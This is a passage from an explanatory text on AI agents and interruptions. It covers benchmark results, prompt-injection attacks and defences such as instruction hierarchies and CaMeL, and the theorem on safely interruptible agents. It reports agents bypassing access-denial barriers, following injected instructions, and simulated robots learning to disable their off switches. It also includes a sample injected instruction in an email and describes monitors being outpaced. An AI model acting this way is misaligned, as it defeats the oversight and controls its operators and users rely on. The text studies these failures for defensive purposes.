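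Corrections mattered most. Most models completed almost nothing without a correction, but Opus completed more than half the tasks within about 15 actions of receiving one. When the message withdrew a condition, the agents often succeeded without receiving the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner.

Zou and colleagues also divided the necessary information among several messages. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with none of the messages and 42% with three. Each message contained something the agents needed, so this doesn't show that more frequent interruptions themselves improve performance. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second and third messages, which the researchers interpret as a later update interfering with earlier ones. But that is a difference of one task, so it could easily be chance.

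Most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message. That is quick enough for a shopping task, but shutting down server 7 takes only one action. This kind of measure scores the final state, so it would count an agent as successful even if it shut the server down before reading the nurse's warning properly and turning it back on.

An agent can acknowledge a message without acting on it. In one example, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point remained in the website's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. The hospital's agent could make the same mistake by thanking the nurse and then running a shutdown script that still listed server 7.

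### Reports that do not say why they matter

A message that begins "correction" at least signals that something needs to change. If the nurse instead sent a routine list of the servers her ward uses, the agent would have to detect that one of them was on its shutdown list.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 200 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents and receives their reports while it continues working. In one example, a sub-agent reports that a program has passed its tests, but another sub-agent has since changed the program. The report contains no sign of this change, so the main agent has to work out that the report is out of date and run the tests again.

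The tasks cover eight situations, including late but authoritative results, outdated reports, duplicates, conflicts and failed sub-agents. Each task has a hidden list of requirements that specifies what the agent must change, keep, avoid and recheck after the report, as well as the result it must achieve. The score is

100 × (P + Q)/2,

where P is the average score for the applicable process requirements and Q is the score for the result, both between 0 and 1. In one run, an agent made the required changes and kept the valid work but didn't check its revision. No prohibited changes applied, so P was 2/3. The result was correct, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

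Across nine agents, average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. To check that the tasks were feasible, the researchers wrote a correct response to each event, and these responses scored between 96 and 99. Three of the agents were also tested without seeing the report, and they scored between 4 and 16, compared with between 19 and 40 when they saw it. So the agents respond to the report, but they score far below the correct responses.

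Duplicate reports produced the lowest average score, 8.6, followed by failed sub-agents at 12.2. A duplicate is a kind of false alarm, because the agent should leave its work as it is. These averages include zeros for runs in which the agent ended the task before the report arrived, and the situations used different tasks, so we can't conclude that agents find duplicates especially hard to recognise. Ending early is still a safety failure, though, if it means the agent never reads the warning.

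Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of delivering the reports. All nine agents completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time during the work (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). In some failures, the agent finished before it had received everything it needed. In others, it acted on an assumption before looking at the evidence. The sub-agents ran separately in the two conditions, so part of the difference for any one agent may be chance, but the difference was in the same direction for all nine.

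A simple remedy, telling three of the agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every report, raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model. Like the flexible latching described earlier, this works only if the agent reaches the right conclusion when it reconsiders its plan.

The benchmark tests how an agent classifies a report, but not whether it would have noticed the danger by itself, because the surrounding software delivers every report. Each task also has only one scored event. The hardest cases for the robot nursemaid were those in which several things went wrong at once, and the benchmark doesn't cover these.

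### Watching and reasoning at the same time

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a framework that gives an agent something much closer to a noticing process. It runs several copies of the same language model at once. Each copy writes to its own block of memory, and the developer decides which other blocks it can read. One copy can therefore watch for events while another reasons, and they can share information without first sending each other text. The models need no extra training.

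For video, the watching copy answers a prepared question about whether each frame contains a new event, which takes a single step of computation. If the answer is yes, the frame goes to the reasoning copy, which works out what happened. For computer monitoring, the agent receives log entries in chunks of up to one second or 1,024 characters, and it has to recognise problems such as a program using more and more memory.

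The researchers tested the monitoring agent on 34 tasks. They compared it with ordinary agents that read the whole log before answering, could answer early, or could skip parts that seemed unimportant. These are the results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Agent | Correct answers out of 34 | Steps of computation | Share of events seen before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything first | 21 | 8,452 | 100% |
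| Can answer early | 16 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Can skip parts | 9 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM was almost as accurate as the agent that read everything, and it answered much sooner. With the smaller model, it got 14 tasks right, compared with 16 for the agent that read everything and 15 for the one that could answer early. These differences are too small to rank the agents by accuracy, but AsyncLLM used much less computation with both models.

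Halving the number of steps saves time but doesn't halve the amount of text, because each step can produce a token for every running copy, and about two were running on average. At the speeds Yakushev and colleagues report for one processor, 3,837 steps with two copies would take about 45 seconds, compared with about 88 seconds for 8,452 steps with one copy.

The good results depended on an extra instruction, which told the agent to worry only about the use of computing resources and to keep its reasoning short. Without it, the larger model reasoned at length about unrelated problems, fell behind the incoming log and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right (at most three). Beaudoin and Sloman designed their filter to prevent this kind of overload. An agent given this instruction might well ignore a different danger, such as an intruder, because someone has to decide beforehand what it should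 look for.

The accuracy figures also combine misses and false alarms, so a designer can't use them to decide where to set a threshold. The video tests give some idea of how well the watching copy distinguishes events from everything else. Given one moment of a football match that deserves a comment and one that doesn't, the best of the three models would score the first higher about 68% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a model trained specifically for video achieved about 56%. The result is impressive for a model with no special training, but a noticing process this weak would miss many threats or raise many false alarms.

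### Does AsyncLLM meet Simon's two requirements?

Simon required a noticing process that runs almost continuously and can set the current program aside. AsyncLLM's design meets the first requirement. The watching copy checks every frame or chunk of log, and the software groups these short checks with long reasoning jobs so that the checks don't have to wait. However, the researchers report average delays, not the maximum delays needed to tell whether the system would meet a deadline. When the agent fell behind its log, its noticing process no longer kept up with events.

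The second requirement is only partly met. AsyncLLM lets one copy signal another, and a developer could use this to pause the reasoning, deal with a threat and resume from the stored memory. But in the video and monitoring agents, the watching copy gives the reasoning copy new input without making it stop. An agent with tools would also need a rule letting the watching copy block or cancel an action.

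Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent working this way could carry out a harmful action before its monitor can intervene. If one copy sends a command every half second and the monitoring copy needs two seconds to recognise a danger, about four commands will go out first. The designer could hold each command until the monitor has checked it, but the agent would lose much of its speed. A reasonable compromise would be to hold only irreversible commands.

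Another disadvantage of using the same model for both jobs is that both copies have the same gaps in knowledge. If the reasoning copy doesn't recognize "WMON-3" as the name of a patient monitoring system, the watching copy won't either, so it adds little protection. A fixed list of servers that the agent may never shut down would be cruder, but it wouldn't share the model's mistakes.

### Counting harm instead of finished tasks

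Nearly all the interruptions in these tests were changed instructions, reports about work or ordinary computer faults, and the scores measure how well the agent did its job. An agent can score well and still be dangerous. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 server shutdowns but turns off patient monitors in the other ten, while a second agent stops to ask a person every time and completes none by itself. The first agent scores 90% and the second 0%, even though only the first put patients at risk.

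Tests of voice assistants treat resuming an interrupted task as the goal. *IHBench* (2026) requires an interrupted assistant to stop speaking, take in the correction and resume at the right step without repeating itself. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) measures how often assistants return to an unfinished report. Five assistants did so 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% after the user asked a question, although their instructions required them to resume in both cases. However, an agent that has just learned about the patient monitors could do serious harm by resuming the shutdown.

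Async-RBench comes closer to a safety test because it lists prohibited changes separately, but its score averages them with everything else. Suppose all four process requirements apply, and an agent makes the prohibited change but meets the other three and achieves the required result. Then P is 3/4, Q is 1 and the score is 87.5. A test of harm would have to report prohibited actions separately, along with how often the agent stopped needlessly. Otherwise, developers who trained agents to score well could discourage them from stopping.

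They would also need a reliable way to judge the results. Li and Shi first asked a language model to rate seven versions of their voice assistant, and it rated all seven higher when they reasoned between interruptions. A judge from a different model family gave the opposite result for all seven. Much of the apparent advantage also disappeared when the first judge was shown only what a user would hear, without the reasoning. For the hospital, a log showing whether server 7 stayed on would be better evidence than any judge's opinion of how thoughtfully the agent responded to the nurse.

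## Malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The nurse who warned the hospital's agent about server 7 was honest, but agents also read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, some of whom add instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In its July 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in the tool results that an agent processes during a task.

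Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise an email about a street party. The email gives the date, asks people to bring chairs, and tells any AI reading it to drop the summary immediately and write a limerick about pigeons. If Maria gets a limerick, the instruction has worked as an attentional interrupt. The only harm is a wasted minute, but a similar instruction could do far more damage if the assistant could also read Maria's bank statements and send emails.

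Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains why this is hard to prevent. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark which tokens are commands and which are data. The model therefore has to infer that Maria wants the line about pigeons summarised, not obeyed.

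### Why apparent urgency is a bad guide

The robot nursemaid ranked its alarms by insistence, a quick estimate of urgency and importance. These estimates could be wrong, but the nannies' signals weren't meant to deceive it, whereas attackers can make a message sound as urgent as they like.

Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 10 by how urgent they sound. Out of 1,000 messages, ten report real emergencies and score between 5 and 9, since some honest people understate the problem. Another five come from attackers, who worded them to score 10. With a threshold of 5, the filter passes all 15, and a third of them are attacks. Raising the threshold to 9.5 would block all ten real warnings and still pass all five attacks, even though a higher threshold is the usual remedy for false alarms.

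A claim of urgency also gives the system a reason to skip the careful assessment that might expose the attack. Claims of authority cause a similar problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that text claiming authority can override safeguards in deployed models.

### Ranking by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions by where they come from. They compared language models at the time to an operating system that gives every program the privileges normally reserved for its core. In their hierarchy, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, which rank above any in third-party content such as web pages and emails.

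The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the developer requires answers in English and Maria asks for bullet points, the assistant can do both. The line about pigeons conflicts with Maria's request, so the assistant should ignore it.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, teaching it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In Maria's case, that means writing an ordinary summary. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. This simplifies the training, but some instructions from strangers are worth following, such as a notice not to switch off a machine.

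Later work refined the training. The 2026 paper on multi-level hierarchies used five levels and penalised a violation more heavily when it overrode a higher level. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

The improvement was uneven. In OpenAI's published results for this training, the score for conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the score for conflicts between the system's own rules and the developer stayed at 0.86. A model could do well on such tests by refusing everything, so OpenAI also checked for needless refusals. The model's score improved greatly on one check and fell by 0.01 on the other. A measure of how much people prefer the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

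Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger collection of attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that such a collection may be mostly one attack repeated. A model trained on a thousand versions of one malicious instruction might still obey a different instruction worded another way.

### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods with experience. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

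| Setting | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

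In the first two settings, the extra safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

A success rate of 0.56% is about one attempt in 180, but persistent attackers still succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them. So the weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, and an attacker who found a vulnerable one could return to it.

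The browser result is impressive, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random. Anthropic says the probes and the classifier fail independently because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That difference makes a shared failure less likely, but an attack might still look harmless at both points.

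But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks meant to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making unauthorised payments. On 1,130 of these attacks, Opus 5 without extra safeguards had a 2.0% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra, but on a set of 1,810 attacks and with safeguards on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so differences between the tests may explain at least part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

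OpenAI's own automated attacker did much worse against Astra, which resisted 99.79% of its indirect attacks. Sol failed 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train Astra, so the Gray Swan figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. TechRepublic adds that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

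Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in one screen-based test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat. But low rates can still matter because one web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 20 will.

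An agent that resists injected instructions may still follow harmful ones from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But when agents were tested without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. An instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions the agent follows, so it does little to protect people the user wants to hurt.

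### Keeping instructions and data apart

A trained model still decides what to do after reading the attacker's text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this by making the plan before any model reads untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two separate models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of the party email to be sent to her sister:

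1. A planning model sees Maria's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets a summary, looks up her sister's address and sends the summary.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the email and returns a summary. The interpreter labels the summary with where it came from and who may read it.
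4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values it will receive and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The line about pigeons reaches only the second model. It might make that model return a limerick, which Maria's sister would then receive, but it can't make the assistant open Maria's bank statements.

The labels deal with a different problem. If Maria asks the assistant to reply to the address given in the email, the plan matches her request, but the attacker can choose the address. The label records that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the reply.

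This supports a guarantee much like the one for a monitored aircraft controller. Only the interpreter can call tools, it makes only the calls in the program, and each call must satisfy the policy. Since the planner finished the program before any model read the email, the email can't cause a call that the program doesn't contain or that the policy forbids. The guarantee holds even if the second model doesn't recognise an attack.

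CaMeL requires Maria's request to be trustworthy, which it may not be if she pastes in text from a stranger. The interpreter and the labels must also work correctly, and the policy must forbid the right things. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. According to the paper, the language's flexible features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. If the program contains a choice, such as accepting the invitation only if the party is on a Saturday, the email can also influence which option the assistant takes.

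### The cost in lost tasks

Separation can make an agent much less useful. *SPA* (2026) describes a related design that also plans first and then tracks where information came from. Its tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in areas such as banking and travel. When the agent planned first but did no tracking, it completed 53.0% of tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded, all in banking. With tracking, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks.

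Most of the loss came from the security checks, which stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan needed to pass untrusted information to a more trusted tool. For example, an agent paying a bill needs the amount and the account number, which are both in a document someone else wrote.

Whether tracking is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one task in 100 involves an attack. Without tracking, about one task in 24,000 would end in a successful attack. Preventing it would mean losing 24% of those 24,000 tasks, or about 5,700. Few people would accept this for an assistant that books restaurants, but a hospital might if a successful attack could switch off patient monitors. The calculation also assumes that attackers keep using the same mix of attacks. If they concentrated on banking, tracking would prevent more attacks.

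Some tasks require an agent to reason about untrusted information. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes protecting the agent's choice of tools and the values passed to them from protecting its judgement. Designs such as CaMeL can protect the tool choices and values. But when an agent has to judge whether a report is true, designers can't keep the report out of its reasoning, because the agent needs it as evidence.

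### True warnings from untrusted sources

Suppose the nurse can't contact the hospital's agent directly, so she adds a comment to the maintenance page for server 7, asking people not to switch the server off because it runs the patient monitors on her ward. Anyone in the building can edit the page. The agent treats her comment as third-party content, the lowest level in the hierarchy.

A model trained to ignore every instruction in tool results might shut down the server. An agent with CaMeL's design could do the same because its plan was complete before any model read the comment. If the operator had asked for all twelve servers to be shut down and the policy allowed it, CaMeL's guarantee would still hold even though the monitors went off. CaMeL keeps strangers from controlling the agent but doesn't check whether the operator's plan is dangerous.

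Agents also need to heed some automatic messages. OpenAI tested whether models respect barriers they meet during office work, such as an error message denying access to a file. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most situations were low-stakes and that the tests left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many attempts. Still, a model has to learn to obey an access error and ignore a line about pigeons, although both arrive as text from outside the conversation.

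### False alarms on purpose

An attacker who can't control an agent may still be able to stop it. Zorz reports that agents hardened against injection can learn to quit when data looks suspicious. An attacker could then put suspicious text in Maria's emails, and her assistant would refuse to summarise them.

Filters can have the same effect if they discard a whole document because part of it looks like an attack. Maria's assistant would lose the date of the party along with the line about pigeons. In a test Zorz describes, one small model with such a filter completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack. This system could still score as very safe if the test counted only hijackings.

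In a hospital, the lost work might be urgent. An attacker could also provoke so many false alarms that staff switch the filter off, and then send the real attack. Axelsson described a similar weakness in alarm systems when staff are used to hearing the alarms go off.

### Allowing a pause but not a command

A compromise is to let untrusted text prompt a check or a pause, but never a new action. The nurse's comment could make the agent delay the shutdown of server 7 while it checked what the server does. A comment asking the agent to shut down server 7 immediately, or to end a pause, would have no effect.

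The designer has to specify the check beforehand. For example, the agent might look up server 7 in the hospital's equipment register, then ask its operator to call the ward. The operator should get the phone number from the hospital's directory, because an attacker could put his own number in the comment. Meanwhile, the agent can carry on with the other eleven servers.

CaMeL could include this rule without weakening its guarantee. The second model would judge whether each comment claims that a planned action could hurt someone. If it answered yes, the interpreter would hold that action. An attacker could force a yes, but holding an action doesn't add a call to the program or change its values. He might also try to force a no on the nurse's comment, so the model should read each comment separately to keep his text from affecting how it interprets hers.

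The rule limits what an attacker gains from a false alarm to one wasted check. As with the delivery robot's needless stops, many wasted checks can do less harm than one miss, but here an attacker can keep adding to them. If each check does 1 unit of harm and switching off the monitors does 10,000, then at 20,000 false warnings for each true one, the checks would do more harm than they prevented.

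If each repeated warning restarted the check, the warnings could also keep the agent paused, like Simon's persistent stimulus. The agent should therefore check each claim once and ignore copies. If it runs one five-minute check for each of the twelve servers, one after another, an attacker could delay the work by at most an hour.

Ignoring copies would be dangerous if the first check gave the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker sends a warning about server 7 before the nurse does, and the equipment register is out of date. The agent would find no monitors listed, end the pause and then ignore the nurse's comment as a copy. Calling the ward would prevent this, so the agent should not rely on the register alone when a mistake could injure someone.

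Some evidence suggests that models can read a stranger's text without obeying it. OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI didn't test whether Astra would act on a true warning posted there.

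A pause also needs someone to resolve it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, lets an agent do at most two of three things without a person's involvement: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The same reasoning suggests that an agent that reads comments from anyone shouldn't shut down hospital equipment without a person's approval.

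Requiring approval reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI tested agents in deliberately confusing office tasks, with and without a policy on when to ask the user. The policy cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Some actions still went ahead without proper approval, and in a real system, an operator who has approved many routine requests might also approve a dangerous one.

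The compromise also assumes that waiting is safe. As with the medical fear module, that isn't true of a system that adjusts a patient's medication every few minutes. An attacker who could pause that system could hurt the patient without issuing any command. If the system kept the current treatment running during a check, it would delay acting on a true warning that the treatment was wrong.

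## Safely interruptible agents: a theorem about learning

An agent that stops for a warning usually loses some reward. If it is still learning, it may learn from those losses to avoid whatever leads to the stops, including the people who stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms don't have this problem and that others need only a small change to fix it. Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button" for dangerous AI. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues call that description misleading, because the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its off switch, which anyone can install.

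### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong's example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it back inside.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box and 1 for carrying one. It has to go outside before it can carry anything, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Without interruptions, going outside is worth 0.9, so the robot should go. If a person cuts short half of its trips, going outside is worth 0.45 on average. A robot that learns from this average will stay inside and sort, and if it can't see the weather from indoors, it will leave the boxes outside on dry days too.

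A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulation in which a robot that people interrupted during training learned to walk to the button, disable it, and return to the spot where it earned reward. The detour barely reduced its total reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a similar test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which a corridor has a 50% chance of trapping the robot until the episode ends. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts one, so the robot can expect a much higher score if it takes a few extra steps to a button that disables the trap.

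An agent can also learn to rely on interruptions, as some agents did when they trained with an automatic backup. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the example of a car that a supervisor keeps on the road during training but not afterwards.

### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components. The trigger, I, gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption. The interruption policy is what the agent does when interrupted, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. The third component, θ, is the probability that the agent responds when the trigger fires. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own policy, the base policy.

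θ is easy to misread as the chance that someone presses the button. It is actually the chance that the robot obeys once they have. It has to rise towards 1, but it can't always start there. If the trigger fired every time the robot reached a certain place and the robot always obeyed, the robot would never find out what its other actions there lead to, and the proof needs it to keep trying all of them.

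One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The robot's rate of random exploration falls in a similar way. With c = 1, the robot ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit and 1% on its ten-thousandth. Another schedule, θ = 1 − c/log t, uses the total number of steps, t. With c = 1, it would take more than 10⁴³ steps before the robot obeyed 99% of interruptions. A smaller c makes the robot more obedient from the start but slows its exploration.

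These schedules account for an operator who interrupts at every opportunity. The box robot doesn't need them, because it completes half of its trips anyway. It could obey every stop from the first day and still learn what carrying a box is worth.

### What safe interruptibility means

A base policy is safely interruptible if, after enough learning, the agent acts optimally on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. More precisely, the definition compares two ways of continuing the interrupted agent's history without further interruptions, one using the base policy and one using the best possible policy. The gap between their expected rewards must shrink to zero as learning goes on. For every trigger and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule for θ that rises to 1 and under which this holds.

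The box robot would therefore continue to value going outside at 0.9, even though the rain reduces the true average to 0.45. It would earn less than a robot that stayed in and sorted. Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss of reward. In their two-state example, an agent that avoids interruptions earns 1.8, while one that ignores them when choosing its actions earns at most 1.75 if it responds to at least half of them, so the policy that collects the most reward is not safely interruptible.

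### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate future reward and move each estimate towards a target, as the deep Q-network does, but they keep the estimates in a table. The entry for action a in state s is Q(s, a). Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate, r the reward just received, γ the discount (0.9 for the box robot) and s′ the next state. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses

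Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In the box robot example, suppose that once outside the robot can either carry a box, worth 1, or return empty, worth 0. Either choice ends the trip. When a person stops the robot in the rain, the interruption policy makes it return empty.

Q-learning's target for going outside is 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9 on every trip, because it uses the value of the best action available outside, carrying a box, even when the robot does something else. This is above 0.6, so the robot still prefers going out. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on a dry trip but 0 on a wet one, because the robot's next action was to return empty. Its estimate settles around 0.45, which is below 0.6, so the robot stays inside.

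The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, changes only how the update chooses a′. Even when a person interrupts the robot, the algorithm draws a′ from the base policy, so a′ is the action the robot would otherwise have chosen. Apart from occasional exploration, that action is to carry a box, and the estimate rises to 0.9 as exploration falls to zero.

This depends on how the software records an interruption. On wet trips, it must record the robot's action as returning empty. If it instead recorded a failed attempt to carry a box, the estimate for carrying would fall to 0.5, Q-learning's target for going outside would fall to 0.45, and the robot would stay inside. This is why Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an effect of its environment.

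The proof for Q-learning also requires a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. It covers only the behavior the robot eventually learns, so it gives no guarantee about how the robot will behave in its first month.

Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer program could generate. No real computer could run this agent. They offer it as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The result shows that intelligence alone doesn't force an agent to resist shutdown, but it isn't evidence about the agents that companies will build.

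### The same blindness in other places

Langlois and Everitt show that the difference between the algorithms depends on the quantity each one ends up optimising. Researchers had first attributed it to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy it follows. That explanation fails because the repaired version of Sarsa is also on-policy. Langlois and Everitt also include evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, regardless of how they earned it. Such a method will favour a policy that disables the off switch if that policy earns more reward.

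They trained four algorithms on a version of the off-switch test and on another test in which the robot can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the robot's later movements random.

| Algorithm | Goes to disable the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
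| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms does the right thing in both tests. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores them whether they come from an operator or from self-inflicted damage. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing which action the software records. If it records the movement the robot intended, Q-learning treats the random stumbling as a property of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. Interruptions would still need the opposite treatment, so someone has to decide in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about.

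### Several learners on one road

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't automatically carry over to several agents learning together. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them when there is snow on the road.

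The original definition relies on an optimal policy, which an agent in a group may not have because the best action depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that the agents keep exploring everything and that, for any given state and set of actions, each update is the same whether or not interruptions are possible. Interruptions can still affect which situations come up most often, and therefore which of several stable outcomes the group reaches.

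Agents have this property if they observe everyone's actions, learn a value for each combination, and use an update like Q-learning's, but not if they record only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random 10% of the time, so it picks 0 in 5% of rounds. When the first agent chooses 0, it therefore earns a point 5% of the time. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, that figure drops to 0.5%. The first agent can't see the operator, so it learns that 0 has become a worse choice.

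The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to exclude the interrupted steps from learning. Deleting data can easily mislead an agent, though. If a robot's interrupt fires only on impact, deleting the interrupted steps would also delete every collision, and the robot would learn that collisions don't happen. The proof avoids this by requiring that interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen actions, not on the outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for neural networks, which might learn too much from the states that interruptions push them into.

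### When the trigger is the agent's own detector

A sensor can trigger the interruption instead of a person. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a robot is interrupted automatically when a sensor detects that it is at the edge of a cliff. Their theorem can therefore apply to an attentional interrupt, with the noticing process as the trigger and the response program as the interruption policy.

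The theorem helps with a delivery robot that loses reward whenever it brakes for a child. With Q-learning and correct records, the lost time doesn't lower the value the robot learns for the street, so the robot has no reason to evade its own detector. The theorem doesn't address habituation, because it concerns only what repeated alarms teach the agent to value.

But the theorem holds for every trigger and every interruption policy, including bad ones. A detector that never fires satisfies it, as does a response that steers into traffic. The theorem also measures time in steps and sets no deadline, so braking a second after the collision would be as acceptable as braking a second before. Engineers need other evidence, such as measured detection rates and run-time proofs like those for aircraft, to show that the system will detect the child and stop in time, and that stopping is safe.

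The exploration requirement causes a further difficulty. If the alarm always fires when a child is in the path, the proof requires the robot to ignore it occasionally and drive on, which nobody should allow on a street. If the robot always obeys, it never tries driving on, and its estimate of that action's value stays where the programmer first set it. A high estimate would attract the robot to streets with children. With a low estimate, the robot would value those streets by what happens when it brakes, and would learn to avoid being stopped, which the theorem was supposed to prevent. Developers could let the robot explore in simulation, but it would then learn the values of the simulated street.

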